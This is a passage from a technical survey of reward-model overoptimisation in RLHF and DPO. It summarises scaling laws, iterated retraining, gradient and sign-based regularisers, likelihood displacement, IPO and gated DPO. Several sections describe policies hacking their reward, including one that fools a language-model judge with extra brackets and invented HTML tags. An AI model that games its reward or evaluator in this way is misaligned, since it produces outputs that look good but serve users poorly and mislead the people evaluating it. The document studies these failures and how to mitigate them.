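Saturation on the old data does little to prevent the correction, because one badly misranked pair can contribute more to the update than thousands of saturated pairs. The old pairs regain influence only if the correction narrows the reward gaps between their preferred and rejected responses.

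### The rise and fall of gold reward

Tracking this failure with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of these labels, froze them, and optimised against them with best-of-n sampling or PPO.

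Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward, R, followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Each curve has its own constants a, which sets the early rise, and b, which sets how soon the decline begins. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and all the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and its gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near that point.

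The formula for the best-of-n curve was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits win rates for methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

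Larger proxy reward models gave better gold scores. With reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy size, and only b varied. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

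### What the comparisons can support

More comparisons improved the gold score in these experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. With M comparisons, the policy's expected gain is at most

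s · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2qM)})

where s is the standard deviation of the gold reward and q is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a new prompt. The KL term limits how strongly the policy can favour good responses. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as s · √(2 log N).

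The bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, so longer reward-model training cannot raise it. Even with q = 1, the data limit the gain to 3.6 standard deviations with 300 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. With 300,000 comparisons, moving the policy further than about 13 nats would not raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

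They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The formula's square-root-of-log shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives, even when the labels were noisy. The theory explains why gains level off but does not predict that gold reward must fall. It also leaves out what networks infer from features that responses share. This inference can extend good judgements to new responses, but it also produced the length bonus in the example above.

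### Retraining in rounds

In iterated RLHF, annotators compare responses from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons and then trains the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy for five epochs from the same base checkpoint, and ran 6,000 PPO steps. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

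In the first round, gold reward fell sharply once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and became negative. In later rounds that restarted the policy from its original checkpoint, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The proxy and gold scores drew closer with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. One likely reason for the plateau is that a better reward model makes fewer errors, so new comparisons reveal fewer of them. The small size of the proxies may also have limited the gains, since larger proxies did better.

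Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest round's comparisons was less effective but still prevented the collapse. The number of comparisons and epochs matched the first round, so the main difference was that a more recent policy had written the responses. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest model.

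A better reward model did not always fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When they sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy from its original checkpoint, results improved every round. They attribute the difference partly to lost entropy, which leaves too little variety in the policy's outputs after long optimisation for further training to work with.

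### Reward models that never stop learning

Ongoing retraining can also fail. The policy generates the responses that annotators see, so it influences the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues show that the full gradient of the policy's objective has an extra term for this influence, which standard iterated RLHF ignores. The policy then exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce those errors. They call this alignment collapse. Their derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum and curves upwards everywhere, which is not true of large networks.

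In a toy experiment, the true utility was a narrow peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network. It received five new labels at each of 4,000 iterations and trained on the latest 50. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. This collapse was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility. The average gradient of such a network can reach zero while many errors remain and no pair is saturated, because correcting one error would make another worse.

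The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. If the reward model overrates a response, labelling that response would lower its score, so the estimate acts as a penalty. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, the policy trained this way won 63 per cent of decided comparisons against standard iterated RLHF on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But this version consulted the simulated annotator each time it chose a response to learn from, which a real developer could not afford. A version that estimated the error from successive reward-model checkpoints won 55 per cent, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the evidence for the practical version is weak.

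Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model without new human labels. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model through a small attention layer. After each policy update, it trains only that layer and the scoring head, using pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. Because the reward model's own scores supply the labels, the Bradley-Terry loss mostly widens existing score gaps. Unlike a human label, it cannot reveal a misranking unless the policy's new internal states reverse the order.

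R2M nevertheless improved the reward model's accuracy on the UltraFeedback test set from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent with one policy and 78.6 per cent with another. For Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. It was 31.0 per cent when only the scoring head was updated, without the internal states, and 25.4 per cent when random noise replaced them, so the internal states seem to carry useful information. Huang and colleagues also add an entropy term meant to enlarge score differences within a group, but the term uses standardised scores, so multiplying every gap by ten leaves it unchanged. It instead favours one response scoring well above the rest.

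### Changing the policy update instead

If fresh labels are too expensive, a developer can leave the reward model frozen and try to keep the policy where its scores are accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) does this by penalising the squared size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards flat maxima of the reward. At a sharp maximum, similar responses get very different scores. If their true quality is similar, some of those scores must be wrong, and the paper derives a lower bound on the Bradley-Terry loss that such errors cause.

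The argument assumes a policy that draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, so its relevance to language models rests on experiments. In one experiment, a policy with 1 billion parameters was trained to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR task), and the reference policy was periodically reset to the current policy. After each reset, the policy's gradient spiked and then shrank. As the gradient shrank, so did the frozen reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's current responses. The reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and lowering β instead did not match this improvement.

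The table gives results for the explicit penalty, in per cent. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers. The GSM8K figures are accuracies on school mathematics problems after training against a language model judge.

| Regularisation | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
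| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty did best in every column. Its main weakness, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, is that a flat maximum can still be wrong. A small policy gradient can also mean only that the policy's responses all get similar scores.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at the sign of each response's advantage, since a wrong sign makes training favour a bad response or suppress a good one. They ask how far the scoring vector u would have to move to reverse the sign. With advantages equal to the score minus the group mean, the answer is

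|advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the response's internal state in the reward model and h̄ is the group average. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses for which this distance is small, and reverses the update for the smallest.

The advantage equals u · (h − h̄), and the distance is its absolute value divided by the length of h − h̄. The distance therefore equals the length of u times the absolute cosine of the angle between u and h − h̄. Hong and colleagues found that late in reward-model training, gaps widen mainly because internal states move apart. That growth cancels in the division, so a wide gap does not by itself make an advantage count as reliable.

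On TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 per cent under ordinary training as the KL divergence grew. With SignCert-PO it stayed around 60 per cent, and the win rate against human-written summaries was 60 per cent, compared with 21 per cent under ordinary training. The advantage disappeared with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where SignCert-PO reached 66.0 per cent, ordinary training 66.9 and a rival method 78.3. When β was 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

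### Does saturation cause the failure?

Most of these experiments vary how far the policy moves against a fixed reward model. The reward model is as saturated when gold reward peaks as when it collapses, so saturation cannot explain the turning point. Instead, the policy moves further from the responses that were compared to train the reward model. Studying the effect of saturation itself requires varying the reward model's training.

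| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, main curves | Distance moved by the policy | Reward model | Gold reward rose, then fell |
| Gao and colleagues, longer training | One or four epochs | Comparisons | No change in gold score |
| Gao and colleagues, more data | Four times as many comparisons | One epoch | Much better gold score |
| Wolf and colleagues, latest data only | Policy that wrote the compared responses | Number of comparisons and epochs | No collapse at high KL |
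| Ono and colleagues, more pairs | 116,000 to 2.3 million pairs, over 1 to 20 epochs | Policy-training methods | Worse policies above about 1 million pairs |

The test of longer training comes closest to isolating saturation. Gao and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so they tested whether more training steps would help and found that they did not. But the test was unlikely to detect harm from growing scores, because best-of-n doesn't depend on the size of the scores and the PPO runs had no KL penalty for larger scores to outweigh.

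Ono and colleagues found harm, which they attribute to overfitting of the proxy. But the number of comparisons and the length of training increased together, so the result does not show that longer training on the same comparisons caused the harm.

The evidence for poor coverage is stronger. Wolf and colleagues prevented the collapse by changing which responses the labels covered, without adding more labels. The scaling results of Aouad and colleagues also support this explanation.

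Overoptimisation can occur without label noise, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the labels always agreed with the gold scores. Independent noise in the proxy scores would not explain the fall in gold reward either. If the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly (half as fast if the gold reward and the noise have equal variances). For gold reward to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being larger for the unusual responses that the policy learns to produce.

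Spurious features can create that pattern. In the GSM8K experiments, an unregularised policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. The judge was an ordinary prompted language model, and the experiment involved no training on comparisons that could saturate. Poor coverage makes spurious features more harmful, because a feature that predicts quality in the training data does the most damage where no labels contradict it.

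Overoptimisation can occur without saturation, and there is no good evidence that saturation alone causes it. Saturation can make the problem worse, though. At a fixed β, the KL penalty weakens relative to the reward as scores grow, and a few rare or mistaken labels can produce very large score gaps. Zhu and colleagues used label smoothing to limit those gaps, and gold reward kept rising where it fell under ordinary training, but the smoothing may also have changed the rankings. A cleaner test would take checkpoints of one reward model from before and after its loss flattened, adjust β to match the spread of each checkpoint's scores, and train a policy against each. Any remaining difference in the gold-reward curves would come from changes in the rankings or relative gaps. Repeating the runs with the same β for every checkpoint would show how much the growth in scale adds.

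## When the policy is itself the scoring function

DPO computes its scores from the policy's own log-probabilities, so any change in a score is also a change in the policy. As the score gaps grow, probability moves from some responses to others. With a separate reward model, growing gaps don't affect the language model until someone trains it on those scores.

### The DPO gradient

DPO gives a response y the score β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Write y₊ for the preferred response, y₋ for the rejected one, and G for the gap between their log-ratios, measured in nats:

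G = log [π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − log [π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)]

The score gap Δ is then βG, and the loss is −log σ(βG). The reference policy is frozen, so its terms contribute nothing to the gradient, and the chain rule gives

∇L = −β · σ(−βG) · [∇log π(y₊) − ∇log π(y₋)]

The factor σ(−βG) is the Bradley-Terry weight. It starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy and the reference policy are identical before training. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 50 nats gives Δ = 5 and a weight of 0.0067. Modest changes per token can produce a gap this large. If each token of a 200-token rejected response becomes 22 per cent less likely, that response alone accounts for 50 nats. A smaller β postpones saturation. With β = 0.01, the weight at 50 nats is still 0.38, while with β = 1 it falls to 0.0067 at only 5 nats.

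The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on which response the policy is more likely to write. In the earlier example, annotators preferred response B, but the reference policy was e⁶⁰ times more likely to write A. After DPO has widened G to 50 nats, the pair counts as correctly ranked and its weight is 0.0067, but the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to write A than B.

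A saturated pair can also keep changing the policy. Under the growth law for a single pair, each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about 2.3 to Δ. With β = 0.1, this adds about 23 nats to G, and going from 50 to 73 nats lowers the loss by only 0.006.

### Why both probabilities can fall

Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100. One training run takes the preferred response to −90 and the rejected one to −140. Another takes them to −150 and −200. G is 50 nats in both runs, so the loss is the same, but the second run has made the preferred response e⁵⁰ times less likely than it was at the start.

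Adding a constant to every score is harmless for a reward model, because the normalising number Z absorbs it, but DPO's scores come from probabilities that must add up to 1. If the log-ratios of all the compared responses fall together, the lost probability has to go to responses that nobody compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example with three possible responses. In its dataset, annotators compared the first two responses twice and preferred each one once. If the reference policy makes those two equally likely, any policy that keeps them equally likely minimises the loss. Probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 therefore fit the data as well as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even though no annotator saw the third response.

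Much of the current analysis of this problem starts from the direction of the two gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small step of gradient descent does to each response. Writing g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, they find

change in log π(y₊) ≈ C · (‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋)

change in log π(y₋) ≈ C · (g₊ · g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

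where C is the step size times β times the weight σ(−βG). Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, an effect that they call gradient entanglement. If ‖g₊‖² is 1, ‖g₋‖² is 4 and the dot product is 1.5, the preferred log-probability falls by 0.5C and the rejected one by 2.5C, so the gap still widens by 2C. With the two lengths swapped, both log-probabilities would rise.

Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns on the TL;DR summarisation data. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more likely. In their synthetic examples, the dot product grew as the two responses shared more tokens. Saturation shrinks C, which slows both movements without changing their direction.

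In likelihood displacement, the preferred response loses probability even as the gap between it and the rejected response widens. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. The failure tends to occur when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. The paper scores this similarity using the model's hidden states, and removing high-scoring pairs from the dataset prevented the failure.

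But a fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's samples is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the paper's experiments, quality at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further.

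### One-sided preferences and the KL penalty

The penalty weight β is supposed to limit how far the policy moves. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that under DPO it cannot do so when the preferences are one-sided. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours the first response, the loss is lowest where σ(βG) equals p, as for a reward model. The best log-ratio gap is therefore

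G = (1/β) · log [p/(1 − p)]

As long as p is below 1, a larger β gives a smaller gap. When p is 1, the logarithm is infinite, so the gap is infinite for any β. The preferred response's probability cannot exceed 1, which limits its log-ratio to at most −log π_ref(y₊), so the gap can be infinite only if the rejected response's probability goes to zero. This applies to every pair with a single label.

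Azar and colleagues' remedy comes from a more general objective, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out:

maximise over π:  E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison distribution, and Ψ is an increasing function that the developer chooses. If Ψ(p) is log[p/(1 − p)], it equals r(y) − r(y′) under the Bradley-Terry model, and the objective is the ordinary RLHF objective. This Ψ goes to infinity as p approaches 1. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so the reward is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Fu and colleagues' PAR bounds the reward in much the same way.

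To see what this does to a one-sided pair, let y′ be either of its two responses with equal probability. The preferred response meets itself half the time, which counts as an even contest, and meets the rejected response the other half, which it always wins. Its reward is therefore 0.75, and the rejected response's is 0.25. Dividing the difference by β gives a best log-ratio gap of 1/(2β), and IPO trains towards it with a squared loss:

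L = (G − 1/(2β))²

The gradient is zero at the target and reverses beyond it, so training shrinks a gap that overshoots. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats, where DPO still has a weight of 0.38. If annotators disagree, the best gap, which minimizes the average squared loss, is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares the best gaps under the two losses, in nats.

| Share p favouring the first response | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
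|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 0.50 |

According to the survey, Azar and colleagues also ran a synthetic bandit experiment, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. DPO was prone to overfitting in this experiment, and IPO could avoid it.

A reward model fitted to one-sided labels has no finite best gap either, but the developer can regularise it before any policy depends on its scores. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) stresses this advantage in arguing that DPO has little built-in regularisation. IPO limits the gap, but it controls only a difference, so both probabilities can fall together, as they can under DPO.

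### Overoptimisation without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, ended by asking how overoptimisation would appear in a method with no separate reward model, and whether a slight decline in its own results was an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* took up the question a year later. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on TL;DR with seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βG), has zero gradient for a pair once βG reaches 1. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

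Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies trained with a weak KL penalty reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. At that point no comparison had appeared twice, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

IPO produced lower KL divergences than the other losses at the same β and was less prone to overoptimisation, with the largest IPO model showing little or none. DPO and SLiC performed about equally, even though SLiC's loss becomes flat at a finite gap. The policy keeps changing after the loss on one pair flattens, because most of the new pairs it sees within a single epoch still produce gradients.

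Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy during training had a clear relationship with the win rate. A response's length explained much more of the variation in its log-ratio for the smallest model than for the larger ones, so the smallest model seems to have learned a cruder rule. Correcting for length during training changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the overoptimisation.

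### Near-perfect ranking and unusable text

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a more extreme case. They trained Llama-2-7B with the Plackett-Luce loss on 5,383 lists of responses to driving situations. Each list ranks four responses by how severe their physical consequences would be. Each response's score was its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a scale factor, which was 0.12 for most lists. Unlike DPO's score, it used no reference policy.

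On 600 unseen lists, the trained model scored the best response highest 99.5 per cent of the time and ordered more than 94 per cent of pairs correctly. But within 504 training steps, or three passes through the data, 96 per cent of its sampled texts had degenerated. Almost all of those repeated the token "textt", which the original model had ranked very low. Li and colleagues ran the trained model on rejected responses and compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's. Of the probability lost, 89 per cent had gone to "textt".

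Runs with two more random seeds collapsed onto the same token. Most runs trained only a small adapter, but updating all the model's weights led to the same collapse by step 250. Li and colleagues had predicted that it would occur between steps 200 and 300.

When the experiment was repeated on 17 model lineages with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed. Six collapsed within 504 steps, and the other eight collapsed when trained three or six times as long. In twelve lineages a single token took over, while in the other two most samples cycled through forms of the word "collision" or "crash". The definition of collapse is fairly broad and includes any run in which one token takes most of the lost probability, even if few samples look broken. Qwen2.5-0.5B counts as collapsed although only 8 per cent of its samples had degenerated.

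### A shift that the ranking loss hardly registers

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying its final hidden state by a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues subtracted the original model's hidden states from the trained model's and averaged the differences across positions and rejected responses. They call this average the common-mode offset. In the six runs they checked, the offsets of individual responses had a median cosine above 0.97 with the average, and the offsets for preferred and rejected responses also pointed in nearly the same direction. Training had moved all of these hidden states by roughly the same vector.

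Adding the same amount to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce loss unchanged, and a shared shift in the hidden states comes close to having this effect on the scores. When Li and colleagues added the offset from the driving run to the original model's hidden states, the scores of both preferred and rejected responses fell by about 65 nats per token, but the gap between them changed by only about 0.2 nats in an average list.

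The offset explains where the lost probability goes. It adds the same amount to a given token's logit at every position, so it can lift one token above the rest throughout a text. This requires a lift larger than the lead that the original model gives its top-ranked token, which was typically 17 to 39 nats. In 510 snapshots taken during training, the collapse token never ranked first at a majority of positions while the median lift was below the median lead. Exceeding the lead is not always enough, though. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three lineages that did not collapse, the lift for the token "e" reached 2.75 times the lead, but "e" ranked first at only 29 per cent of positions and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

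Several interventions tested whether the offset causes the collapse.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add only the offset to the original model's hidden states | The collapse token ranks first at nearly every position in rejected responses |
| Add only the rest of the change at each position | The collapse token rarely ranks first |
| Add the offset while the original model writes text | The collapse token dominates on every held-out prompt; random shifts of the same length have no such effect |
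| Subtract half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits | Degenerate samples fall from 100 to 0 per cent on 60 prompts |
| Keep the offset out of the rejected responses' scores during training | No token takes over in the main Llama-2 run |

Adding and subtracting the offset gives strong evidence that it can cause the collapse and that it sustains the collapse in the driving run. Which token the text collapses onto seems incidental, because when Li and colleagues removed the part of the offset that pointed towards the collapse token, the text collapsed onto a different one. Subtracting the offset restored ordinary text but not the answer format that the training was meant to teach.

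The position-specific part of the change can also cause collapse. It lifted a token in some OLMo runs at six times the basic training length, even though penalties kept the offset under control. An offset does not always do harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred driving responses, with no ranking loss, also produced a large shared offset, but it lifted no token by more than 3.4 nats.

### Why ordinary DPO avoided the collapse

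Li and colleagues explain this by saying that DPO saturates much earlier than the per-token loss. They count a loss as saturated when Δ reaches 5. With a scale factor of 0.12, the per-token loss reaches that point at an average gap of about 42 nats per token. DPO sums the log-ratios over the whole response, so with β = 0.1 it needs a total of 50 nats, or about 0.3 nats per token for the average 182-token response in their UltraFeedback data. The per-token loss would need a total of about 7,600 nats over a response of that length.

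The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on the same UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO, a published loss, also averages log-probabilities per token without a reference policy, but it uses a larger scale factor and adds a target margin. The SimPO rows come from runs that updated all the weights. Win rates are against the original model, with a separate reward model as the judge.

| Loss | Training length | Gap at saturation, nats per token | Lift divided by lead | Degenerate samples, % | Win rate, % |
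|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99 | 25 |
| Per-token ranking with reference policy | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99 | 26 |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 10 |
| SimPO | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80 | 7 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1 | 66 |

Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss made almost no difference, so the reference policy did not protect DPO. Early saturation plausibly did, but the policy still kept changing. The length of DPO's offset grew from 14 to 44 between the shorter run and the longer one, while the win rate barely changed.

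Two results suggest that early saturation isn't the whole explanation. SimPO saturates at 2.4 nats per token, far below the median lead of 17.5 nats in these data, but it still collapsed in the longer run. Li and colleagues also tested DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which would delay saturation until about 92 nats per token, but the lift never exceeded the lead in any DPO run. Whether a loss adds or averages the log-probabilities may therefore matter for reasons other than where it saturates.

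Most of these runs began with base models, whereas developers usually start preference training from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tried SimPO from its developers' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B checkpoint, with the official settings. No single token came to dominate, but the policy still got worse with more training. When they tripled the training length, the policy's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 67 to 75 per cent, while its win rate against the starting checkpoint fell from 63 to 34 per cent. A second reward model gave nearly the same win rates.

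Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate was −0.78. This correlation is harder to interpret than the SimPO comparison, where only the length of training changed. The 17 runs used different losses, and DPO happened to combine modest ranking accuracy with good text.

The collapse results apply mainly to per-token scores without a reference policy, which is not how most developers would run DPO. Each result outside the main settings also comes from a single random seed. The experiments show that a policy can collapse even when its ranking accuracy is excellent, but they do not show that ordinary DPO is likely to cause this.

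### Delaying saturation with a gate

In ordinary DPO, a pair can saturate mainly because the rejected response has become extremely unlikely. The upward push on the preferred response then fades too, since the same weight scales both updates. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report an example from Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. On average, the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 nats and that of the preferred responses fell by 11.90, so the gap grew by 14.45 nats even though the preferred responses had become much less likely. The log-probability of the policy's most likely outputs rose by 5.85 nats. Earlier work uses the term "squeezing effect" for this concentration of probability on outputs that were already likely.

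Their method multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β · [log-ratio of y₊ − g · log-ratio of y₋])

The gate g is close to 1 while the rejected response is reasonably likely, and falls toward 0 as the geometric mean of that response's token probabilities drops below a threshold (0.1 by default). The optimiser treats g as a constant, so the policy cannot lower its loss just by changing g.

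Suppose the preferred response's log-ratio is −10, the rejected response's is −60, and β is 0.1. Under DPO, the gap is 50 nats and the weight is 0.0067. If g is 0.1, the gated gap is −10 + 6, or −4 nats, and the loss pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.60 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.06. If both log-ratios dropped by another 10 nats, DPO's loss would not change, but the gated gap would fall by 9 nats and the gated loss would rise.

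Mouiche and Bahi tracked the saturation coefficient, β · σ(−Δ), averaged over held-out pairs. Where there was a gate, they computed Δ from the gated gap. The table shows the percentage by which the coefficient fell over the first 4,500 training examples.

| Model | Anthropic data, DPO | Anthropic data, gated | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 43.5 | 24.8 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
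| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9 | 23.7 | 67.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2 | 6.4 | 21.2 | 19.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight cases. The exception, LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, had little saturation to delay. A second version of the gate, which uses the least likely tokens in the rejected response, also slowed the decline in the same seven cases but increased the decline from 5.0 to 14.3 per cent in the eighth.

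None of these runs came close to full saturation on average. If the weight started at 0.5, the largest fall in the table would still leave it at about 0.16. The average weight on held-out pairs can stay well above zero even when some pairs are saturated, because wrongly ranked pairs have large weights.

Part of the slower decline follows from the gate's definition. When the rejected response's log-ratio is negative, the gate shrinks the gap for the same policy, which makes the coefficient larger. The changes in log-probability are better evidence that the gate alters training. In the Pythia example, the preferred responses gained 1.17 nats with the gate instead of losing 11.90, and unrelated responses lost 1.42 nats instead of 27.55. The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew less, by 8.48 nats. The preferred responses also gained probability in all eight combinations of model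 and dataset.

The gate delays saturation but does not prevent it. With the default settings, g never falls below about 0.007, so the gated gap still grows without limit if the rejected response keeps losing probability. At g = 0.1, the rejected response has to fall roughly ten times as far to produce the same saturation. Raising the threshold closes the gate earlier and lengthens the delay. In the Pythia setting, the coefficient fell by 34.2 per cent with a threshold of 0.001 and by 24.0 per cent with 0.15.

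The evidence that gating improves answers is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated policies' responses in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and loss, but the test used only 30 prompts and no human judges.

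## Losses that limit the gap or restore the signal

IPO and gradient gating change how hard the loss pushes on a DPO pair as its score gap widens. Many other losses do the same, for reward models as well as for DPO. They can be sorted by the gap at which the push on a correctly ordered pair stops or reverses. The table gives the push, −dL/dΔ, at four gaps, where positive values widen the gap and negative values narrow it.

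| Loss | Formula | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log σ(Δ) | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | never |
| Exponential | exp(−Δ) | 1 | 0.135 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | never |
| Target margin of 1 | −log σ(Δ − 1) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.00012 | never |
| Hinge, margin of 1 | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stops at 1 |
| Squared, target of 0.5 | (Δ − 0.5)² | 1 | −3 | −9 | −19 | reverses at 0.5 |
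| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.9 log σ(Δ) − 0.1 log σ(−Δ) | 0.4 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.100 | reverses at 2.20 |

The squared loss here is IPO's, written in terms of Δ and without a constant factor.

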